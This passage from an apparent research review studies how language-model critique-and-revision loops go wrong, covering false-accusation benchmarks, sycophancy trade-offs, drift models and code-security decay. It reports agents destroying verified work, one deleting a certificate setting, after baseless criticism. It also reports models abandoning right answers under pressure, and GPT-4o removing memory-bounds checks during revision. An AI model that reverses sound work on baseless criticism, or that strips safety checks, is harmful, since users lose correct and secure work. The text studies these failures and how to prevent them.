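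Mao and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage in GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3. A rule against undoing verified work without new evidence that the agent could check in the workspace cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. A gate that blocked irreversible actions when the transcript showed signs of a false confession or neglected evidence cut it to 10.8%. But every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would get a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rule or the gate would also block valid corrections.

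### Models that resist good advice

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, ran nearly the opposite experiment, giving feedback only on wrong answers. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. It explained the mistake without revealing the answer, and the model being corrected could try again up to ten times.

Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below what a model could have reached by using all the feedback. On competition maths problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% short, and on graduate-level science questions 3 to 8% short. Jiang and colleagues sorted the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong on four sets of questions by cause. They attributed 63% to 100% of the failures to how the model handled clear and accurate feedback, depending on the set and on whether the model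 used extended thinking.

Madaan and colleagues, by contrast, traced most of the failures they examined in *Self-Refine* to bad critiques. Jiang and colleagues supplied a much better critic, which exposed the reviser's own limits.

Some of these failures, which Jiang and colleagues call "resistance", look more like inability. No model got above 20% on a made-up form of multiplication, even after ten rounds. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. The cause is unclear. Jiang and colleagues found no consistent link with the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. When they sampled 25 new answers and discarded any the model had already tried, accuracy improved but still fell short of the target.

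Models make better use of feedback on more ordinary requests. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without a user's comments. When the experimenters had deliberately damaged the original responses, a large model's revisions satisfied the feedback 86.3% of the time without the comments and 95.6% with them. A small model improved much more, from 42.7% to 77.9%. The large model could find most of the problems alone, so much of its apparent responsiveness to the feedback didn't depend on reading it.

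Jiang and colleagues measured missed corrections but not false reversals, so a reviser that accepted every criticism would have done well in their experiment. A reviser could do well on CAVE-Bench by rejecting every criticism, because it measures false reversals but not missed corrections. Neither study alone shows whether models are too compliant or too stubborn, and the same model could be both.

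### Firmness at the expense of openness

Making models more resistant to pressure can also make them worse at accepting good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviours in four small open models. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If it was wrong, the model received a note supporting the right answer.

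The table gives averages over four sets of questions, before any attempt to reduce sycophancy. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure (%) | Wrong answers corrected by evidence (%) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 0.68 |

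The two Llama models scored below 0.5 because a user's unsupported opinion changed their answers more often than relevant evidence corrected them.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models with pairs of better and worse responses. Some pairs taught a model to keep a right answer under pressure, and others taught it to correct a wrong answer when given evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, training against pressure cut Llama-3.1's rate of abandoned answers by 33 points, but also cut its rate of evidence-based corrections by 54 points. On a maths dataset, training Llama-3.1 only to use evidence raised its rate of corrections by 15 points and its rate of abandoned answers by 12.

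Training against pressure produced the trade-off on three of the four datasets for each of the Llama and Gemma models, although some of the losses were only a few points. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training improved Llama-3.1 in both respects. Qwen3, which already resisted pressure well, became less resistant on all four datasets. Training on both kinds of pair together helped, but every model still showed the trade-off on at least one dataset.

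A possible reason is that the models use many of the same artificial neurons for yielding to pressure and for using evidence. Ma and colleagues ranked each model's neurons by how much they contributed to each behaviour. On one dataset, the two top-50 lists shared between 32 and 45 neurons, depending on the model. Reducing the effect of these shared neurons would therefore tend to weaken both behaviours. All four models are small, so larger ones may separate the two better.

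Prompts can produce the same trade-off without training. Bui used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, and gave each model 238 valid hints and 238 mistaken ones. With stronger instructions to stand firm, the models rejected more mistaken hints but also more valid ones.

### Recording the evidence before reading the critique

Bui's own method, Thinking-in-Bets, is meant to make revisers more selective by having them assess their work before they read the feedback. The agent writes a private list of the main claims behind its work. For each claim, it records a confidence between 0 and 1 and the supporting evidence, such as a test that passed. It also lists the options it rejected and why.

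When feedback arrives, the agent works out which claims the feedback concerns and leaves the others alone. Its next step depends on how confident it was earlier and how specific the feedback is.

| Recorded confidence | Vague feedback | Specific feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | Keep the work and ask what failed | Check the reported fault and revise only if the check confirms it |
| Below 0.5 | Ask a question before editing if several claims could be at fault | Fix that claim and preserve the rest |

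In one coding session, the agent's work passed all 153 hidden tests. A simulated user then said the cookie handling didn't seem right and told the agent to redo it. The standard agent apologised, rewrote the code and broke three tests. The agent that used Thinking-in-Bets had already recorded a confidence of 0.95 in the disputed feature, backed by a passing test. It kept the code and asked which case needed changing.

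The timing of the record mattered a lot. Bui tested it with five Gemini models on reports and calculations. The models received mistaken criticism of 75 sound drafts and valid criticism of 25 flawed ones. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Method | False reversals (%) | Successful corrections (%) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 54.7 | 96.0 | 0.71 |
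| Record written after reading the criticism | 45.3 | 96.0 | 0.75 |
| Record written before, without confidence values | 42.7 | 92.0 | 0.75 |
| Full record written before | 12.0 | 92.0 | 0.90 |

Bui also had the models judge whether finished code met each of its requirements, before and after a vague complaint. The standard agents reversed 12.25% of their correct judgements, while agents with a record written beforehand reversed only 0.02%. The complaint lowered the standard agents' confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code was right, so it gave them almost no useful information.

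On the hard academic questions, a simple instruction to stand firm unless the feedback contained new evidence achieved much of the improvement that Thinking-in-Bets did. For the four models tested on these questions, Thinking-in-Bets raised balanced accuracy by 6 to 7 points over the standard agent, but by only 0.2 to 3 points over the instruction.

Results were worse on SycEval, a set of questions with both correct and incorrect pushback. Thinking-in-Bets reduced false reversals for all five models, but balanced accuracy fell for four of them. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, false reversals dropped from 9.4% to 5.4%, while balanced accuracy dropped from 77.4% to 70.2%. The method made the model resist pushback more often without making it better at distinguishing correct pushback from incorrect.

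Recording guesses also worked badly when the first draft was weak. In a financial analysis task, the smaller models often started with a wrong calculation, and most of the feedback was helpful. Because these models held on to their recorded guesses, 3.5 Flash completed 50% of the tasks instead of 74%. In coding sessions that mixed valid and mistaken complaints before the work was finished, the combined balanced accuracy of four models fell from 0.714 to 0.635. Recording a guess only when the agent was unsure raised it to 0.675. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, this version scored 0.837, compared with 0.735 for the standard agent.

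Only 25 of Bui's 85 main comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All five models came from Google, where Bui works. Simulated users wrote the criticism in the coding sessions. The best evidence for the method comes from finished work that the agent had already checked.

Over repeated rounds, a reviser can also start to treat earlier criticism as evidence. In one session, an agent had met all six goals of its task and kept the work after a vague complaint. When it next updated its record, it cited that complaint as evidence that the work needed revision. After another complaint, it rewrote the code, and the new version met only one of the six goals. A record protects the work only if the agent keeps earlier criticism separate from evidence.

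A similar record might have saved the harbour proposal. Before the first critique, the generator could have written that the weeks after dredging were needed to separate the effects of oxygen and temperature. The reviser would then have had a reason to filter out the dredgers' noise instead of deleting the data. But the reviser still couldn't have asked the critic a question, because a standard loop has no step for that. It also had no test to run, so its confidence would have been based only on argument.

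### What decides which failure appears

The critic's apparent authority seems to matter. In CAVE-Bench, accusations from an authority figure led to more harm on average than any other kind of pressure. When accusations appeared in the project's standing instructions and notes, agents accepted them and damaged the work in 39.7% of runs. These comparisons involve different tasks, which may explain part of the effect. Ma and colleagues ran a cleaner test by presenting the same evidence either as a reference note or as the user's opinion. The models corrected fewer errors when it came as an opinion, with drops of 7 to 15 points. Apparent authority can therefore make a reviser more likely to accept good evidence as well as bad advice.

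Specific criticism is also more persuasive, whether or not it is right. When Jiang and colleagues replaced a bare statement that the answer was wrong with a detailed explanation, Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy on competition maths rose by 27 points, to 73.3%. In Ming and colleagues' experiment, adding invented details to a baseless complaint roughly doubled the damage to GPT-4o's performance. The reasoning model o4-mini, however, lost about 5 points after a baseless complaint but only 2 after one with invented scholarly evidence, which may have given it specific claims to check.

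The ability to check criticism could reduce both errors at once, whereas authority and detail mainly make a reviser more willing to change. Several results fit this view. Reasoning models resisted misleading judges better, and Bui's method worked best after the agent had run tests. Asking for written evidence helped only when the agent had something concrete to cite. When it had to answer exam questions from memory, the record often contained filler such as "checked manually". But GPT-5.6-Sol's deletion of the certificate setting shows that a reviser also has to act on what it finds.

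Whether a reviser accepts criticism without testing it also depends partly on the software that runs the model. Grok-4.5 damaged correct work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code but 43.1% in OpenCode, another coding agent, even though it overlooked the supporting evidence about equally often in both. MiniMax-M3, by contrast, did less damage outside Claude Code.

No experiment has varied authority, specificity and ability to check together, and none of these studies used research ideas. A critic of research ideas often makes specific, plausible objections, and the reviser usually can't test them without doing some of the research. Both conditions make the reviser more likely to accept the objections. If the objections also lean toward caution, the reviser will carry much of that bias into the next draft.

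## How small biases compound over rounds

Over many rounds, the bias a reviser picks up from its critic could grow, level off or cancel out. On tasks with right answers, two measurable rates are enough to predict which will happen.

### Accuracy over repeated rounds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured how models' answers change on a second try at a question. The confidence level (CL) is the probability that a correct answer stays correct after revision, and the critique score (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. Their later paper, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), uses these rates to predict accuracy after any number of rounds.

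Let A(t) be the share of answers that are correct after t rounds. In the next round, a fraction CL of those answers stay correct, and a fraction CS of the others become correct:

A(t+1) = CL · A(t) + CS · (1 − A(t))

Accuracy stops changing when as many answers break as get fixed. This level is the *fixed point*, A*. Setting A(t+1) and A(t) both equal to A* gives

A* = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting A* from both sides of the first equation shows that the gap to the fixed point shrinks by the same factor, CL − CS, in every round:

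A(t) − A* = (CL − CS)^t · (A(0) − A*)

Suppose CL is 0.90 and CS is 0.30. The fixed point is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%, and the gap to it shrinks to 60% of its previous size each round. The table shows two models with these rates, one strong at the start and one weak.

| Round | Accuracy from a start at 90% | Accuracy from a start at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 80.4 | 62.4 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 67.4 |
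| 4 | 76.9 | 70.5 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 72.3 |

The same loop lowers the strong model's score and raises the other model's until they converge on the same score, which the two rates determine. Errors compound, but the strong model's loss per round shrinks as it approaches that score, from six points in the first round to less than one in the fifth.

At the fixed point, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones equals CS / (1 − CL), which is three to one in the example. A model that starts at 95% accuracy has 19 right answers that a round could break for every wrong one it could fix. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses this as a break-even rule, under which a round helps only if CS is greater than (1 − CL) multiplied by A / (1 − A), where A is the accuracy before the round. The multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a round that breaks more than about 5% of the right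 answers does net harm even if it fixes every wrong one.

If the loop never fixes anything, CS is zero and accuracy falls toward zero. With CL at 0.98, a loop would keep 90% of its right answers after five rounds and half after about 34. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the same result for a long chain of agents. Without verification, any steady failure rate eventually corrupts all the work, but a steady chance of catching errors prevents total collapse, however long the chain.

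Accuracy can also stay stable while many individual answers change. When GPT-4o faced a baseless complaint in Ming and colleagues' experiment, it reversed roughly 24% of its right answers and corrected 63% of its wrong ones. If those rates held in every round, accuracy would approach a fixed point of about 72%, and each round would shrink the remaining gap to 13% of its previous size. Nearly all the loss in accuracy would come in the first round, but individual answers would keep switching between right and wrong.

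### How well the model fits

To test the model, Yang and colleagues estimated CL and CS from a single round, predicted the next rounds and compared the prediction with five actual rounds. They did this for some of the 64 combinations of eight language models and eight sets of tasks. The measured curves followed the predictions closely, but they judged this from plots and reported no measure of the error.

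They also tested the claim that initial accuracy doesn't affect final accuracy. They started Llama3-8B at six accuracy levels between 0% and 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same value each time. When they stopped the loop from changing right answers, which makes CL equal to 1, accuracy rose toward 100%, as the formula predicts. When they used the prompt "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, the school maths problems, accuracy fell toward a fixed point below its starting value.

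The loop in these tests was simpler than most. Each new round repeated the question and included the model's latest answer, but no written critique or earlier drafts.

The 2024 paper gives measured rates for 11 models, and we can calculate the fixed points from them. These are the figures for four of these models on GSM8K, in percent.

| Model | First answer | After one revision | CL | CS | Fixed point (calculated) |
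|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 95.9 | 5.6 | 58 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 33.8 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 88 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have nearly the same fixed point, but GPT-3.5 Turbo approaches it from below and GPT-4 Turbo from above. GPT-4 Turbo broke a smaller share of its right answers, but it started with more of them, so looking only at the first revision can make it seem worse at self-correction.

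The rates also depend on the prompt. When Yang and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged Llama3-8B to find errors, the share of wrong answers it corrected on GSM8K (CS) rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but the share of correct answers it kept (CL) fell from 91.7% to 77.7%. This lowers the fixed point, the accuracy that repeated revision approaches, from 84% to 68%. Since the model starts at 71%, the loop would reduce its accuracy under the more critical prompt instead of improving it.

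Reitich found that the rates also depend on what the reviser reads. Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading the other's worked solutions. On the second attempt, Llama fixed 32 wrong answers and broke 114 right ones, while Mistral fixed 263 and broke 10.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often revision breaks right answers or how often it fixes wrong ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. As Reitich points out, the loop might have broken eight right answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all nine wrong ones. Developers need a record of each answer before and after revision to know which happened.

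### What the critic and reviser each contribute

CL and CS describe the whole loop, so neither says whether the critic or the reviser is at fault. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) separates the two with a formula for systems that flag doubtful claims and then rewrite them. In the notation used here, it amounts to:

- CS = (chance that the critic flags a wrong answer) × (chance that the rewrite fixes it)
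- 1 − CL = (chance that the critic flags a right answer) × (chance that the rewrite breaks it)

The loop turns a right answer into a wrong one only when the critic wrongly flags it and the reviser then breaks it. If the critic flags 20% of right answers and the reviser breaks half of those, 90% of right answers stay right, which is a CL of 0.90.

### A simple model of drift

Research proposals have no right answer, so we need another way to describe how they change. The model below is only an illustration. It doesn't come from a published paper, and its numbers are invented.

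Imagine that we can place proposals on a line from safe to bold. Let x(t) be the position of the proposal after t rounds and m a safe point that the critic favours. In each round the critic suggests moving the proposal a fraction b of the way toward m, and the reviser makes a fraction a of the suggested move. The remaining distance is then

x(t) − m = (1 − ab)^t · (x(0) − m)

The table shows how much of the original distance remains, in percent, for three pairs of critic and reviser.

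| Rounds | b = 0.3, a = 0.9 | b = 0.3, a = 0.3 | b = 0.05, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 91 | 96 |
| 3 | 39 | 75 | 87 |
| 5 | 21 | 62 | 79 |
| 10 | 4 | 39 | 63 |

If either a or b is zero, the proposal doesn't move, so drift requires both a biased critic and a compliant reviser. Because drift depends only on the product of a and b, halving the critic's bias slows it as much as halving the reviser's acceptance. But lowering acceptance, unlike reducing bias, may also make the reviser reject good advice.

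Drift toward m does harm only if m is worse than the starting point. Suppose a proposal starts at 10 on the line, the critic favours 4, and the best position for this user is 7. With b = 0.3 and a = 0.9, the proposal moves to 8.4, 7.2, 6.3, 5.7 and 5.2. The first two rounds improve it, and the next three make it too safe. The final version is worse than the second revision but still closer to the best position than the first draft was.

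In this model, separate runs also grow more alike. If two proposals start 10 units apart and their critics favour the same safe point m, the distance between them shrinks by the same factor each round. With b = 0.3 and a = 0.9, they are about 2 units apart after five rounds. This happens even if m is an excellent proposal, so a loop can improve every idea and still leave its user with less variety to choose from.

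### Random and systematic errors

A critic can also make mistakes that favour no particular direction. Suppose the critic makes one mistake per round, and each moves the proposal by one unit. If every move is toward caution, the proposal has moved 5 units after 5 rounds and 25 after 25. If each move is equally likely to go either way, many cancel out, and the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of rounds, to about 2 units after 5 rounds and 5 after 25. Averaging over many runs brings the random drift close to zero but does not remove the systematic drift.

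Random errors tend to cancel out in direction, but the harm they do to quality does not. A working program can break in many ways, so random edits usually make it worse. On tasks with right answers, even an unbiased critic can do damage, because every change from a right answer to a wrong one lowers accuracy. Random errors are more likely to damage a proposal's details than to make it less bold.

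Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error with image generators in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*. In their loop, a critic finds where a generated image doesn't match the user's prompt and writes a longer, improved prompt. A second copy of the image model, called the teacher, receives the improved prompt, and the first copy is trained to imitate the teacher while seeing only the original prompt. The critic's advice therefore changes the model itself, which affects every later image.

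The longer prompts add details beyond the correction. When an image showed three monkeys instead of four, the critic corrected the number but also added a mossy log and golden sunset light. To test whether the model would pick up such habits, Li, Chen and colleagues told the critic to include a sunset in every rewrite while still diagnosing errors as before.

Before training, 2.2% of the images from the model SD3.5-M showed a sunset. After five rounds of training with a fixed teacher, over 80% did. In another version, the team replaced the teacher at the start of each round with the newly trained model, which had already picked up the previous teacher's bias. The sunset rate then reached 98% within two rounds. Updating the teacher made the drift faster, but repeated training with the same bias was enough to cause most of it.

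Random errors, by contrast, left most of the improvement from training intact and didn't change the rates of unwanted habits. The team replaced a quarter or half of the critiques with critiques meant for other images, so the advice was wrong but had no consistent direction. For a standard training method, the score for matching the prompt fell from 30.2 to 29.7 with a quarter replaced and to 27.8 with half, compared with 19.6 for the untrained model.

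Li, Chen and colleagues prevented the takeover with a method called Hindsight Twins. The critic writes its longer prompt with a blank where the error was, and the blank is filled with the correction in one copy and the mistake in the other. The model learns only from the difference between the copies, so the sunset, which appears in both, cancels out. With this method, the sunset rate stayed below 4%.

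They also added some of the critic's rewriting back in, over six rounds of training. The table shows what happened with the sunset critic.

| Share of the rewrite added back | Images with a sunset (%) | Score for matching the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 30.2 |
| A quarter | 95.4 | 28.2 |
| Half | 99.5 | 23.6 |
| All | 99.6 | 16.0 |

Even a quarter was enough for a nearly complete takeover. The drift model gives a similar result when the critic pushes all the way in every round (b = 1). With a = 0.25, 18% of the original distance remains after six rounds. The comparison is loose because each round of training included 60 updates to the model.

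A habit can spread without appearing in every critique. In one training run with the ordinary critic, only 4.5% of the rewrites mentioned warm light, but 25.9% of the final images showed a sunset.

These experiments are good evidence that systematic errors accumulate and random ones mostly don't. They are weaker evidence of how fast a text loop drifts. A text loop normally leaves the model unchanged, so each new task starts afresh, and it might run for three rounds instead of hundreds of training updates. The experiments also tested a bias in lighting, chosen because it was easy to count, rather than a bias toward caution.

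### Chains of learners and their shared prior

The idea that repeated transmission can bring out a hidden preference predates language models. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied a chain in which each person learns a language from the previous person's sentences and then produces sentences for the next. They assumed that learners use Bayes' rule to combine a *prior*, how probable each language seems beforehand, with the evidence in the sentences. This gives an updated set of probabilities, the *posterior*, and each learner picks a language at random according to these probabilities.

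They proved that the chain converges to the prior. After enough generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, whatever the first person spoke. The amount of data passed on affects only how fast the chain converges. They explain that the first speaker's language is a single piece of information, while the prior influences learning in every generation.

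The proof rests on one step. Let h be a language, d the data a learner sees, and P(h) the prior. If learners in one generation hold each language with its prior probability, the next generation holds language h with probability

Σ P(h|d) · P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself, and under fairly general conditions the chain approaches it from any start.

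This might apply to proposals as follows, again with invented numbers. Each agent reads a draft, decides whether the underlying idea is bold or safe, and writes its own version. It starts by assuming that 20% of ideas are bold, and drafts give the right impression nine times out of ten. If a draft looks bold, Bayes' rule gives only a 69% probability that the idea is bold, because safe ideas are so much more common. If the first idea is bold, the probability that it is still bold is 63% after one agent, 43% after two, 32% after three and 23% after five. This happens without any agent criticising boldness, because each reads an unusual draft as slightly more ordinary than it was.

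With two languages, Griffiths and Kalish calculate the long-run share of one as the rate of switching to it divided by the sum of the switching rates in both directions. With right and wrong answers in place of the languages, this becomes the accuracy formula, CS / (1 − CL + CS). *MarkovScale* (2026) reaches the same formula for repeated revision by LLMs.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

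- All learners share the same prior and the same way of producing data.
- Each learner sees only the data from the previous one.
- Learners know how likely each language is to produce given sentences.
- Learners pick a language at random according to the posterior probabilities.
- The chain can't get stuck in one language while others remain out of reach.

If learners always pick the most probable language, rather than choosing each language at random in proportion to its probability, a weak preference can have a strong effect. In one of Griffiths and Kalish's examples, a prior only slightly above one half gives the favoured language the same long-run share as a much stronger prior would, because every ambiguous sentence counts in its favour. It is an open question which kind of learner language models resemble more. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) investigates this by testing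 whether their decisions look random or deterministic.

Researchers have applied the theorem to language models. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to estimate the probabilities that models assign before they are given any data. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues showed in 2024 that the theorem extends to a model that learns repeatedly from its own output, provided its learning approximates Bayes' rule. But *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* also found that when models were retrained on their own text, some features of the language did not change steadily in one direction.

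A critique and revision loop differs from such a chain because every agent also sees the user's task. Because the task stays the same each round, the loop should converge to outputs that are probable under the model for that task, not to a general average. In self-refinement, the same model also writes the first draft from the same task. If drafting and revising followed the same probabilities, first drafts would already be typical of the end point. Unusually bold drafts would tend to become more ordinary and unusually dull ones bolder, so the average over many runs would not change.

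The theorem therefore explains how one bold idea can fade, but not why a loop's output should become more cautious on average. That would happen only if the critique and revision prompts favoured caution more than the drafting prompt did. The theorem also doesn't predict that separate runs will become more alike, since the end point is a range of outcomes rather than one.

### Constant rates, memory and a single safe point

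The accuracy recursion and the drift model both assume that every round works like the one before. This is unlikely, because easy corrections come first. Suppose a loop starts with 100 wrong answers, of which it can fix only 50, each with a 60% chance per round. On average, it fixes 30 of the 100 in the first round, so CS is 30%. In the second it fixes 12 of the remaining 70, and CS falls to 17%. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) likewise divides errors into those a checker can detect and those it can't, and the undetectable ones set a minimum error rate.

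The same reasoning applies to right answers, since the ones that are easily changed to wrong answers tend to change early. Yang and colleagues found that CL and CS stayed nearly constant over several rounds, but showed this only for Llama3-8B. Reitich found that average rates can predict poorly when the mix of easy and hard problems changes, and that using separate rates for each difficulty level reduced the error.

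For research ideas, the best test of steady compounding comes from *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), which reran a system for generating scientific hypotheses with zero, one and five rounds of critique. The test used four problems and five runs per setting, and all runs on the same problem began with the same five hypotheses. An LLM judge decided whether matched final hypotheses proposed different mechanisms. Beyond the variation between repeated runs of the same setting, most of the difference appeared between no critique and some critique, and five rounds changed little that one round had not.

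This is evidence against a constant pull, which would have produced a clear difference between one round and five. But the judge recorded only whether the mechanism had changed, so it could have missed a gradual loss of boldness within the same mechanism.

The drift model can allow for this if the critic's pull, b, weakens over rounds. Suppose b starts at 0.3 and halves each round, while the reviser's acceptance stays at 0.9. After five rounds, 56% of the distance remains, compared with 21% when b is constant, and further rounds remove almost nothing. Most of the damage then happens in the early rounds, so cutting five rounds to two would help less than the constant model suggests.

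Memory is another complication. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, only the last answer went back to the model, but the reviser in *Self-Refine* can see every earlier draft and critique. That could slow drift, because the reviser could restore deleted material, but it could also make later rounds worse. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) found that LLM reviewers who saw an earlier exchange of questions and answers sometimes started to criticise the answers instead of the work. Telling them to review only the work reduced the average number of false alarms slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5. A loop with memory may therefore raise more mistaken objections as the history grows, which would lower CL over time.

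The third assumption, that the critic pulls everything toward one safe point, may be the weakest. A critic can make a proposal's method more cautious without changing its research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes research agents whose critic raised between 21 and 26 points per run, most of which the agents adopted. The critic never changed an agent's research question, but in every run it changed how the agent measured or compared the results. In one run, the agent had planned to judge its method by how smoothly certain data changed over time. After the critique, it instead counted false alarms and missed cases in years it had not used for calibration.

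The agents accepted most of the critic's feedback without moving to a safer topic, and the new measure seems to have been better. They also checked the earlier research that the critic cited before using it, so they exercised some judgment. These few runs show that the central idea doesn't always drift, but there are too few to show how often it does.

*HLER* (2026), a multi-agent system for economic research, offers weaker evidence of the same kind. In 12 runs, revision raised the average clarity score by 2.1 points out of 10 and the novelty score by 0.3. But the agent that requested the changes also gave the scores, so if it favoured caution, its scores might not have reflected a loss of novelty.

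### Testing the critic and reviser together

If the argument for drift is right, a conservative critic and a compliant reviser do more damage together than either does alone. A search found no experiment on text that varies both. The closest text experiment is *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), which keeps the reviewer, and therefore its bias, the same and changes how its comments reach the model solving a maths problem. In one version the solver has to acknowledge the critique, and in another the critique appears directly in its working context. The paper separately records whether the reviewer found a real problem, whether the solver changed its answer and whether the change fixed the problem. This is a good way to study how revisers use advice, but it doesn't test the effect of a more conservative critic.

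The image experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues come closer to testing the argument, because they combined two critics with four levels of how much rewriting the model absorbed. When the model learned only the corrections, its score for matching the prompt was 30.7 with the ordinary critic and 30.2 with the sunset critic. When it absorbed the full rewrites, the scores were 26.5 and 16.0. The critic's bias therefore lowered the score much more when the model absorbed the full rewrites, as predicted. The two sets of scores come from slightly different versions of the trained models, which makes the 0.5-point gap unreliable but can't easily explain the 10.5-point gap.

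A direct test on research proposals would need at least two critics, one neutral and one cautious, and two revisers, one selective and one compliant. Researchers would run all four pairs on the same first drafts and have experts rate each round's output without knowing which pair produced it. With the illustrative values used earlier, the cautious critic and compliant reviser would leave 21% of the original distance after five rounds, the cautious critic and selective reviser would leave 62%, and both pairs with a neutral critic would leave all of it. If the neutral critic's proposals became just as safe as the cautious critic's, revision itself would have to be the cause.

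## Loss of correctness on tasks with a right answer

Correctness is easier to follow from round to round than boldness, because researchers can score every draft of a program or a maths solution against tests or an answer key. In most experiments on the loss of correctness, only the researchers see these scores, so the model has to judge whether the work needs changing without an external check.

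### Unneeded repairs

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) tested two lightweight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, in a loop with no external check. Each model searched a program for bugs, fixed what it found and then searched the result again. It saw only the current program, without earlier versions, test results or the problem the program was meant to solve. The programs were C++ solutions that people had submitted to 20 competition problems, 40 per problem.

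Each round, the model rewrote the whole file in one version of the loop and fixed only the bug it considered most important in the other. The table gives two rates, in percent, for runs in which the model always chose its most probable next word. The damage rate is how often a round broke a correct program in runs that began with one, and the repair rate is how often a round fixed an incorrect program in runs that began with one.

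| Model and type of edit | Damage rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one bug per round | 29.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemini, whole file | 16.5 | 10.1 |
| Qwen, one bug per round | 42.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen, whole file | 9.9 | 1.9 |

All four loops broke correct programs more often than they repaired incorrect ones. Both rates fell when the models chose their words with some randomness, but the breakage rate was still higher.

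Some runs never settled. In one, Gemini changed a length from l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back in the next round, and both times its explanation supported the opposite edit. Some of these cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the final program was correct depended on when the loop stopped. Fixing one bug at a time produced far more cycles than rewriting the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a full rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a small edit may need another edit to compensate.

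They also found a pattern of activity inside Qwen that separated the programs it judged buggy from those it judged sound. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, which preserved every correct program but left every buggy one unrepaired. The intervention did not make the model better at telling correct programs from buggy ones, much as instructions to stand firm made revisers reject good advice along with bad.

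A developer would normally tell a reviewer what the program is for, which should reduce false alarms. Stronger models may also raise fewer of them.

### What the instruction asks for

Ordinary tests can miss damage such as security flaws. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten C and Java programs in which scanning tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 revised programs. The loop had no separate critic or external check. Scanning tools and human reviewers examined every version, but the model never saw their findings.

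| Instruction | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Run faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| Improve the code, with no further detail | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the earliest rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. The abstract also reports a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The original programs had none, so this percentage must compare two later points, but it is unclear which.

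The model added vulnerabilities even when it was told to improve security. About 27% of the rounds with this instruction made the code more secure. Most of these were among the first three rounds, when the model added missing input checks or handled errors properly. Later rounds introduced subtler flaws. For example, the model often replaced calls to a standard library with its own code, or added layers of encryption that didn't work together properly.

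In one case, the model responded to a request for speed by removing the checks that stop a program from writing outside its allotted memory. By the tenth round, it had written complicated code that risked that error. Programs that grew more complex also tended to have more vulnerabilities, with a correlation of 0.64. None of this looks like a drift toward caution, so repeated revision can damage work even without a conservative critic, as long as each round adds something that goes unchecked.

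The experiment exaggerates how one-sided the process is, because programs that start with no known vulnerabilities can only stay the same or get worse. Requests for new features also add code, which creates more places for flaws. One model produced all 400 programs from only ten originals.

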